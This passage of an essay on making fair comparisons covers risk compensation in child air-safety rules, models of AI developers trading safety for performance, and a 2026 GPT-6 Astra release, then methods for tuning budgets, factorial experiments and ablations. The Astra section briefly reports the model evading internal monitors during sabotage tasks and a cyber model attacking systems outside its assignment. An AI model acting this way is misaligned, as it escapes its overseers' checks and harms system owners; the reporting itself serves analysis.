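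The FAA has estimated much greater harm. Its 1995 report to Congress predicted a net increase of 82 deaths over ten years, and its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) predicted 72. With Newman's central inputs, almost every family would have to switch to driving to cause 72 extra deaths in a decade. If families drove at the average risk, about a fifth of them would be enough. The FAA expected only some parents to drive, so it must have assumed a much higher risk per switched journey than Newman's group did. The FAA and Newman's group agree that the rule could cause net harm, but that doesn't make 72 a reliable figure.

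The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, argued that the FAA expected too many families to switch. The American Academy of Pediatrics also supported the rule and claimed that no data backed the FAA's concern, but Newman and colleagues disputed that claim. A break-even share is only the share of families who would have to switch, however, and the share who actually would switch depends largely on the extra fare.

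Changing the fare could also improve the rule. Miller, in *Tips from Other Journals*, describes a proposal to let parents reserve the next seat free when a flight isn't full. More children would then use child seats, and parents would have no new reason to drive. A test of only the original rule would miss this option. The proposal would also cost much less than the original rule, which, at an extra $200 per round trip, would cost about $1.3 billion per death prevented even if nobody switched to driving.

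### AI developers who trade safety for performance

Companies, like drivers, can respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether AI safety breakthroughs always make systems safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives an example in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act on human values and share it with every developer. Some years later, the systems in use are as risky as before because developers used the breakthrough to pursue more performance.

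*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a related model in which competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety determines the chance of a disaster, and performance determines how well a developer competes. The paper computes a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own spending.

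A simpler calculation with one developer shows which assumptions matter. Suppose the chance of disaster is $\theta x^2$, where $x$ is performance and $\theta$ measures how dangerous a given level of performance is. The developer chooses $x$ to maximise

$$B(x) - D\theta x^2$$

where $B(x)$ is what performance is worth to the developer and $D$ is the developer's own loss in a disaster. A safety breakthrough halves $\theta$. Before it, the chance of disaster was 2%.

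| Value of more performance | Change in performance | New chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the present level | none | 1% |
| Each 10% increase is worth the same | up 41% | 2% |
| Each extra unit is worth the same | doubles | 4% |

In the last row, performance doubles, so $x^2$ quadruples while $\theta$ halves. The breakthrough has therefore doubled the risk, although the new system would be safer than the old one at the same performance.

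The value of extra performance depends on how close the competition is. A small gain may decide who wins when two developers are almost level, but it changes hardly anything when one is far ahead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage. It also finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because the rivals may learn that they are close together or far apart.

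Hostility between rivals also affects the risks they take. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competing states and finds that a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. When hostility is high, it may use the technology before it catches up.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* examines firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at human level or above. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and increases the risk of disaster. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on how many firms are racing. Subsidising safety-conscious developers may also fail to reduce risk if their competitors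 are nearly as safety-conscious, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.

These results are theoretical, so they show what could happen rather than how often it does. The evidence on cars is a reason not to assume complete compensation, but it is only a rough guide to how AI companies behave. Drivers can die in their own crashes and aren't usually racing each other, whereas an AI company may bear only a small part of the harm it causes and may be racing its competitors.

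The outcome also depends on the type of rule. A rule that requires developers to use a new safety technique allows all three outcomes in the table. A rule that caps the chance of disaster at 2% excludes the 4% outcome, if a regulator can measure that chance.

### Safeguards that make a release possible

A safeguard may lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Suppose the model would cause 100 units of harm without the safeguard and 10 with it. Testing the model with the safeguard on and off would show a reduction of 90 units. But if the company would not have released the model without the safeguard, customers would have kept using an older model that causes, say, 4 units. The safeguard then adds 6 units of harm by making the release possible.

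The release may still be a good decision, because the new model also has benefits. But the 90 units are the right measure only if the company would otherwise have released the model unprotected.

Outsiders rarely know whether a company would have released a model without the safeguard. If $q$ is the chance that it would have, the safeguard prevents 90 units of harm with probability $q$ and adds 6 with probability $1-q$. It reduces expected harm if $90q > 6(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above about 6%. So in this example, even a small chance of an unprotected release justifies the safeguard on harm alone.

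### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, bars the company from deploying a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model rated "Critical", the next level up, also needs safeguards during development.

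On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and stated that the model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and now judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later but limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

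OpenAI did not say what it would have done if the safeguards had failed its tests. It might have delayed Astra for months or given the whole model only to vetted customers, and each possibility gives a different baseline for comparison.

OpenAI's policy suggests that the company would not have released Astra without safeguards, but its leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds the condition that overall risk must not increase.

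The delay is better evidence than the policy, because delaying a product costs a company money. But the Critical rating wasn't the only cause of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites an incident in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident, so we can't attribute the whole slowdown to the policy on Critical models.

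If the alternative was not to release Astra, it should be compared with the models people would have used instead, such as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%, so Sol failed to refuse almost five times as many (41% versus 8.5%). But Astra is much better at hacking. With the same number of attempts, it would do more harm than Sol if each request it didn't refuse did more than five times as much damage. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, so these percentages aren't the shares of attacks that would succeed.

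Astra's safeguards are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage tasks. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

### Restricted access and GPT-6 Cyber

Restrictions on Astra can also change what other people use. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work, including defensive security. Even before the release, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models often refused requests from many defenders. Defenders can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security workers. Its Blue level offers general models with adjusted safeguards, and its Red level offers specialised cyber models.

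The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some researchers consider the Blue level too restrictive because it puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If an attacker can switch to such a model, refusing the request prevents only the extra damage that Astra would have made possible. A full count of the effects also has to include the flaws that Astra would have found but that a defender may miss after switching to a weaker model.

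The restrictions also changed within about two months. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research and also rated Critical, to selected Red customers. The company plans to extend access to all approved Red customers. The September limits were therefore partly a decision about who would get these capabilities first, so comparing them with permanently restricted access would give the wrong estimate of their effect.

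Giving defenders a head start could reduce harm, but a test of Astra with and without safeguards wouldn't detect that reduction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Each fix made before attackers find the flaw protects people who have never used an OpenAI model. Independent verification of the company's results is still limited, according to *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* (International Business Times Australia).

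Customers' behaviour will also affect the total. In a test, GPT-6 Cyber attacked systems outside its assignment in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If real work resembled the test, customers would have to run the new model about 79 times as often to cause as many violations. Even without running it more, they could lose some of the benefit by checking its work less often and catching each violation later.

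## How to make or check a comparison, and when to stop re-optimising

The steps below cover what people do with a product and the other things a comparison can leave out. Most of these mistakes leave a visible sign, so the list can also help someone check a comparison they didn't make.

| Step | Choice to make | Usual mistake | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision | Who will act on the answer, and when | Testing one part when the decision is about a whole design | The comparison has a winner but no buyer or user |
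| 2. State the need and the scarce budget | What every design must do, and what total they share | Copying a dimension of the old design into the requirements | The only reason for a limit is that the old design has that value |
| 3. List the variables the change affects | How far to follow the effects | Stopping at the nearest parts | A part overheats or sits idle in one design only |
| 4. Choose which may vary | What the decision-maker can change in time | Freeing only the variables that help the favourite | One design has new parts throughout and the other has none |
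| 5. Tune each design with equal effort | How many trials, hours or dollars each one gets | Borrowing the baseline's settings from elsewhere | A design's best setting is at the edge of the range tried |
| 6. Test interactions | Which changes to test together | Adding up effects measured separately | No run includes two changes at once |
| 7. Repeat at the intended scale | Which sizes to test | Trusting one small test | Every result comes from the same size |
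| 8. Include responses in use | Whose behaviour could change | Assuming that people will carry on as before | The result gives harm per use but not the number of uses |
| 9. Report what stayed fixed | What a reader needs to judge the result | Publishing only the winning scores | The report gives the final settings but not how many others anyone tried |

### A bus route

Suppose a city runs ten diesel buses on a route where passengers need a bus every ten minutes from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Each diesel bus stays out for all 16 hours. An electric bus can run for 10 hours on one charge, so if the city keeps its timetable and charges the buses only at night, it needs 16 electric buses. If the buses also charge during longer waits at the end of the route, the city needs 11.

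A diesel bus costs $90,000 a year and an electric one $70,000. Chargers on the route add $60,000 a year.

| Fleet | Buses | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel, present timetable | 10 | $900,000 |
| Electric, present timetable | 16 | $1,120,000 |
| Electric, longer waits | 11 | $830,000 |
| Diesel, shorter waits | 9 | $810,000 |

If the city must replace one worn-out bus next month, the present timetable is the right test, and an electric bus fails it. For a fleet that the city will buy in three years, planners can rewrite the timetable, and electric buses then cost $70,000 a year less than the present diesel fleet.

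But the planners should also consider a new timetable for diesel buses. These don't need to charge, so the city could shorten the waits and manage with nine buses. Diesel is then cheaper by $20,000. If the city also wants to limit exhaust fumes, it should add that limit in step 2, before it sees the costs.

A rule that every bus must run for 16 hours without charging would have excluded the 11-bus plan from the start. That rule describes how a diesel bus operates, but passengers only need a bus every ten minutes.

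The planners can list the affected variables by tracing the effects of the change. Electric buses need chargers, the chargers need a larger power supply, and the charging stops change the drivers' breaks. If the drivers have to agree to new breaks and can't do so before the purchase, the timetable is fixed for this decision.

### How much tuning each design gets

Suppose design A scores 80 after one trial of its settings and 82 after fifty, while design B scores 74 after one and 86 after fifty. Which design scores higher depends on how many trials each one gets.

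| | A after 1 trial (80) | A after 50 trials (82) |
|---|---|---|
| B after 1 trial (74) | A wins by 6 | A wins by 8 |
| B after 50 trials (86) | B wins by 6 | B wins by 4 |

Someone who favours A can report an 8-point win, and someone who favours B a 6-point win, both from correct measurements. Requiring equal effort rules out both comparisons, but the better design still depends on how much effort that is. A is better for someone who can run only one trial of each, and B for someone who can run fifty. If each score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials, B overtakes A at the eleventh trial.

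B after fifty trials is 6 points better than A after one, but it takes 49 more trials. At $1,000 a trial, each extra point costs about $8,200. A factory that will use the settings for years may find this cheap, but a workshop making a single part probably won't.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found real cases of this. They compared two methods of sorting sentences into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and a neural network did after that.

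The researchers ran 50 random trials of each method, then estimated the best score that someone should expect after any smaller number of trials, $n$:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \leq v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

Here $\hat{P}(V \leq v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less. Its $n$th power is the chance that all $n$ trials score $v$ or less, so the whole bracket is the chance that the best of them scores exactly $v$. The formula needs no extra experiments because it uses trials the researchers have already run.

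The estimate is slightly low on average because it allows the same trial to count twice. If two trials score 70 and 80, the formula gives 77.5 for the expected best of two, rather than 80. This bias may not matter much. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better.

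*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), which analyses the 2019 method, explains how researchers can be misled about model size by their tuning budget. With little tuning, they may conclude that a small model beats a bigger one, and with more tuning, the opposite.

Giving each design the same number of trials isn't always fair either. In the sentiment test, a trial took 39 seconds for the neural network and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression. The network needed about 16 trials, or ten minutes, to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%. Logistic regression could run 400 trials in that time, and its best result after only 50 was 39.8%. So it was still ahead by running time at a point where it was behind by number of trials. (The two methods ran on different hardware, so this comparison is rough.)

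In another test, Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words in a model, using running time as the budget. A fixed list of numbers for each word was best with a budget under two hours. A larger pretrained language model, left unchanged, was best between about six hours and a day. With ten days, it was better to train that language model further.

They also reran four models from a published comparison. The simplest needed about 2 random tuning trials to match its published accuracy, while the new model that the comparison favoured needed about 20. This suggests that the baselines had received less tuning. With many trials, all four did substantially better than their published scores, and their ranking changed with the number of trials.

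Equal effort may be impossible when the old design has had years of tuning. The comparison can then show that the new design is better but not that it is worse, much like a test at the old design's best settings. *Show Your Work* gives the example of a language model that other researchers had tuned for 1,500 rounds. A new model that beats it with less tuning is better, but if the new model loses, the cause could be either the model or the lack of tuning.

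The range of settings matters as well as the number of trials. In one study in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, Philipp (2021) trained each network with 40 starting learning rates and found that the best rate varied enormously between networks. Without such a wide search, Philipp would have concluded that some kinds of network can't be trained.

### One factor at a time, or several together

Suppose an engineer wants to test seven variables, each with two settings. The simplest plan changes one variable at a time. A *full factorial* plan tests every combination, so each extra variable doubles the number of runs. A *fractional factorial* plan tests a selected subset of those combinations, changing several variables at once in a balanced pattern.

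| Plan | Runs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 8 | The effect of each variable at one setting of the others |
| Fractional factorial, 1/16 of the combinations | 8 | The average effect of each variable, if pairs of variables don't interact |
| Fractional factorial, 1/8 | 16 | Average effects even if pairs interact, but not always which pair is responsible |
| Fractional factorial, 1/2 | 64 | Average effects and the interaction of each pair |
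| Full factorial | 128 | All of these, and interactions among three or more variables |

Changing one factor at a time and running a fractional factorial both take eight runs here, but the fractional factorial measures each effect more precisely. Changing one factor at a time compares only two runs for each factor. The fractional factorial compares the average of four runs with the average of the other four, which cuts the variance of the estimate to a quarter.

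However, the smallest fractional plans can attribute an effect to the wrong variable. In the earlier example, the design scored 100 with neither change, 95 and 97 with each change alone, and 110 with both. Suppose we add a third change that does nothing. A four-run plan might include it only in the runs that have both of the other changes or neither. Those two runs average 105 and the other two average 96, so the third change appears to add 9 points, all of which come from the interaction between the first two.

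Factorial plans are most valuable when results are noisy. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel calculated that measuring an effect to within half its size takes at least 64 runs when the effect is about as large as the noise. A factorial plan can use those 64 runs to test eight variables and the interaction between every pair, as precisely as if all the runs tested a single variable.

### The case for changing one factor at a time

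Modern textbooks generally discourage testing one factor at a time. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) argue that it is sometimes the better way to improve a design, even though it gives less information about why the design improved. They note that Friedman and Savage (1947) recommended it for finding the best settings but gave no criteria for when to use it. Daniel later suggested using it only for effects at least four times as large as the noise.

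A short calculation supports Daniel's rule. If the noise follows a bell curve and the effect is four times the noise's standard deviation, a single pair of runs has less than a 1 in 400 chance of showing the effect in the wrong direction. If the effect equals one standard deviation, the chance is about 1 in 4.

Frey and colleagues tested an adaptive plan, in which the engineer changes one variable, keeps the change if the result improves, and tests the next variable from there. They simulated it with data from 27 published full factorial experiments covering 66 measured results. With the same number of runs, the adaptive plan tended to produce larger improvements than fractional factorials when the noise was less than a quarter of the size of the effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of all the effects.

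The second situation is surprising because this plan can't measure interactions. But it tests each variable alongside the best settings found so far, so it can benefit from an interaction without identifying it.

One of their data sets comes from a machine that uses small explosions to spray a ceramic coating onto metal. The coating should have as few pores as possible. With the best fuel mixture and spraying distance, its porosity was:

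| | 2 explosions per second | 4 explosions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low gas flow | 2.13% | 1.02% |
| High gas flow | 2.17% | 4.57% |

Doubling the explosion rate roughly halves the porosity at low gas flow but more than doubles it at high flow. Averaged over all 16 combinations in the experiment, the faster rate makes the coating worse (6.3% porosity against 4.7%). Someone who chose every setting by its average effect would therefore pick the slower rate and get 2.13% porosity.

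An adaptive plan can find the 1.02% coating, but whether it does so in one pass depends on which variable the engineer tests first. Suppose they start with high flow and the slower rate. If they test the flow first, they keep the low flow, then test the faster rate and reach 1.02%. If they test the rate first, they reject the faster one, then switch to low flow and finish at 2.13%. A second pass through the variables would correct this. Noise could also mislead them, because switching to low flow at the slower rate reduces porosity by only 0.04 percentage points.

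Engineering students seem to prefer this way of working. *Experimentation and its Role in Engineering Design* (Magee and Frey, 2006) describes a contest in which teams chose among 81 possible paper aeroplanes and lost $10 of their score for each test flight. Most teams ignored the lecture on factorial plans and instead guessed, tested and adjusted. They typically ran three to seven experiments, while the smallest suitable factorial plan needed nine. They also apparently earned more than they would have with a factorial plan. Magee and Frey call this evidence "purely anecdotal".

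You can adapt as you go and still change several variables at once. *A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods* tried four methods on problems with two variables and found that the two adaptive methods beat the two that fixed every run in advance. The better adaptive method was steepest ascent, which changes both variables together in the direction that improves the result fastest.

No plan suits every system. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, the statistician George Box imagines a game in which one player chooses a plan and a devil's advocate then chooses a system to defeat it. The advocate chooses a system with large interactions to defeat one-at-a-time testing, and a surface with many bumps to defeat steepest ascent, which can get stuck on a small bump.

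### Noticing a mistake in the test

Simple comparisons also make it easier to notice when a result is wrong. *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (Savoie and Frey, 2012) describes an experiment by MIT researchers with 54 engineers, who had a median of 12 years' experience. The engineers used a simulation of a small catapult to find the settings that would land a ball nearest a target.

The researchers had put a mistake in the simulation that swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms, so the heavier arm seemed to throw the ball further. They told the engineers to treat the simulation as if a colleague had just given it to them. Half the engineers used an adaptive one-at-a-time plan, and the other half used an eight-run fractional factorial.

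Afterwards, 14 of the 27 engineers in the one-at-a-time group identified the arm as the problem before anyone told them there was a mistake, compared with 1 of the 27 in the other group.

Savoie and Frey think the number of changes between runs explains the difference. Any two runs in the fractional plan differ in four of the seven variables, so predicting which will throw further means estimating four effects and adding them up. When only the arm changes, an engineer just needs to know that a heavier arm should shorten the throw.

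Video recordings support this explanation. Engineers in the one-at-a-time group looked surprised 85% of the time when the mistake affected a comparison and 40% of the time when it didn't. In the fractional group, the figures were 48% and 42%, so their surprise had little to do with the mistake.

The experiment covered one simulation, one mistake and one organisation, and engineers who had days to study the results might have done better with the fractional plan. Still, with little extra work, an engineer can use a factorial plan for the main measurements and add a few runs that change one variable from a familiar baseline, to check that the results make sense.

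### What removing a component shows

In an *ablation*, a researcher removes one component from a finished design and measures how much the score drops. The drop shows what the component contributes to that design when everything else stays the same.

The drops from separate ablations don't have to add up to the total benefit. The 110-point design loses 13 points without its first change and 15 without its second, a total of 28. But the design with neither change scores 100, so the two changes together add only 10 points.

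A component can also matter even if removing it alone changes nothing. Suppose a server has two power supplies and can run on either. Removing either one alone makes no difference, but removing both shuts the server down.

Ablation can also overstate how much a new design needs a component, because the other settings were chosen to work with it. Suppose a model scores 90, drops to 80 without the component and recovers to 88 after its developers retune the rest. The component adds 10 points to the finished model as tuned, but only 2 points matter to a team deciding whether to include it in the next model. For this reason, *Show Your Work* treats an ablated model as a separate design that needs its own tuning.

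Philipp found that tuning can change how useful a component looks. His nonlinearity coefficient measures how far a network departs from a straight-line relationship between input and output. When he tuned nonlinearity for each network, the effects of several popular components on accuracy changed greatly. Some of their apparent benefit may therefore have come from changing nonlinearity, which designers can also do in other ways. *Skip connections*, which carry signals past a layer, still gave some benefit of their own.

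The performance drop without retuning is sometimes the right figure. If a drone's sensor fails in flight, the rest of the design can't be changed to compensate. To measure how well the drone flies after such a failure, an engineer should disable the sensor and change nothing else.

### Larger sizes, real users and the written report

A test at one size can't show whether a method's lead will hold at larger sizes. Suppose a new method leads by 6 points in a small test, by 4 in one ten times as large and by 2 in one a hundred times as large. If the trend continues, the lead will disappear at a thousand times the original size. The new optimisers' advantage over AdamW shrank with model size in a similar way. When a full-size test costs too much, tests at three smaller sizes can at least show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

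A small trial with real users can show whether a new design changes how they behave. If a drone company fits a longer-lasting battery, some customers may fly further from home and run out of power there. The company could compare how long the old and new batteries last and how often customers with each one lose a drone.

Readers then need to know what the test held fixed and how hard the testers tried to optimise each design. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. About 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of settings searched. In the 90% that didn't give the number of trials, a reader couldn't tell how many the losing model had received. A report can supply most of this information in one sentence: "B beat A by 4 points after fifty trials each, on the same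 data and with the same motor, which we did not vary."

### Objections to re-optimising

One objection to re-optimising is that people can make any design they favour win if they are free to keep redesigning it. This is a real danger, partly because trying more settings raises the best score by luck alone. If fifty settings are equally good and the measurements have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the fifty scores will be about 4.5 points above the settings' true level on average. A team can guard against this by setting the same limit on trials for both designs in advance and then retesting each design's best settings.

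The limit on re-optimising should cover redesign as well as tuning. If the supporters of B can replace its motor after a loss, the supporters of A should have the same chance to change their design. Otherwise the result will depend on how much work each side is willing to do.

A redesigned product may exist only on paper, while the current one has years of test results. The drone calculation, for example, left out the limits of real motors. A comparison should therefore identify which figures are predictions. If the current design scores 100 in tests and the new one is predicted to score 104, give or take 10, the team should build a prototype before deciding.

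Switching costs are another reason to keep an existing design. A company that changes its drone's motors may need new tools, spare parts and training. Suppose these cost $200,000 and the new design saves $5 per drone. The change pays for itself after 40,000 drones, so a company that expects to sell 10,000 should keep the old motors. It should ignore what it has already spent on the old tools, because it can't recover that money whichever design it chooses. A new company has no old tools to replace, so the new design may be better for it.

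The objection I find most persuasive is that giving each design its own settings makes it hard to tell what caused a difference. If B wins with its own motor, rotors and software, the result doesn't show how much B's battery contributed. Researchers who want to understand the battery should keep the rest the same. A team that also needs to know which design performs better can test each design with both sets of settings, as in the drone table.

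### A flaw that every design shares

Using the same flawed test for every design can still rank them correctly, as long as the flaw affects them all about equally. Machine-learning researchers normally choose a model's settings on one set of examples, the *validation set*, and keep a separate *test set* for the final score. Textbooks forbid choosing settings on the test set because doing so makes the final score too high.

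Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the damage done by choosing settings with the test set. They compared eight models on each of five tasks. For each model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and picked the best combination once with the validation set and once with the test set. They repeated the process 30 times with different splits of the data.

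Tuning on the test set raised every model's average score, by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on an image task and by 1.0 to 1.6 on a paraphrase-recognition task. But the ranking stayed the same on three of the five tasks. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbouring models with almost equal scores swapped places, while the top model stayed first.

The ranking is much less reliable if only some models have their settings chosen on the test set. On the paraphrase task, the best model scored 86.2% and the runner-up 86.0% when both models' settings were chosen on the validation set. The runner-up scored 87.1% with settings chosen on the test set, so it would have appeared to win if it alone had been tuned this way. Fregonara and colleagues warn against mixing the two kinds of score for this reason.

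Their result also depends on equal, fairly small searches with random settings. A team that tries thousands of settings, or adjusts them after each test score, could gain more than its rivals.

The same conditions can affect designs differently. For example, giving dense and mixture-of-experts models the same short training probably hurt the mixture-of-experts models more. Someone checking a shared test should therefore ask whether its flaws could favour one design.

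### When to stop

A team can stop re-optimising when further work is unlikely to change its choice. This is the case if the new design already wins at the old one's best settings, or if the losing design can't catch up. For example, if A scores 90 and a physical limit keeps B below 85, there is no reason to keep tuning B.

The team usually has to weigh the cost of more work against the chance that it will change their choice. Suppose A is ahead and another round of work on B would cost $20,000. The team thinks the round has a 10% chance of making B the better choice, in which case switching to it would gain $100,000. The expected benefit is $10,000, so the team should stop and build A. If the chance were 30%, the expected benefit would be $30,000, and another round would be worthwhile.

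Earlier rounds can help the team estimate that chance. If the last three rounds improved B by 4 points, 1 point and 0.2 points, and B still trails by 5, more tuning of the same variables probably won't close the gap. The team may still have reason to try a variable it has held fixed, particularly one that interacts strongly with B's main feature.

How long a team should spend optimising also depends on how easily it can change the design later. It can switch software settings next week if it finds better ones, so it can choose quickly and keep testing. It should spend longer on the shape of a wing, because a later change would mean replacing the factory's moulds.
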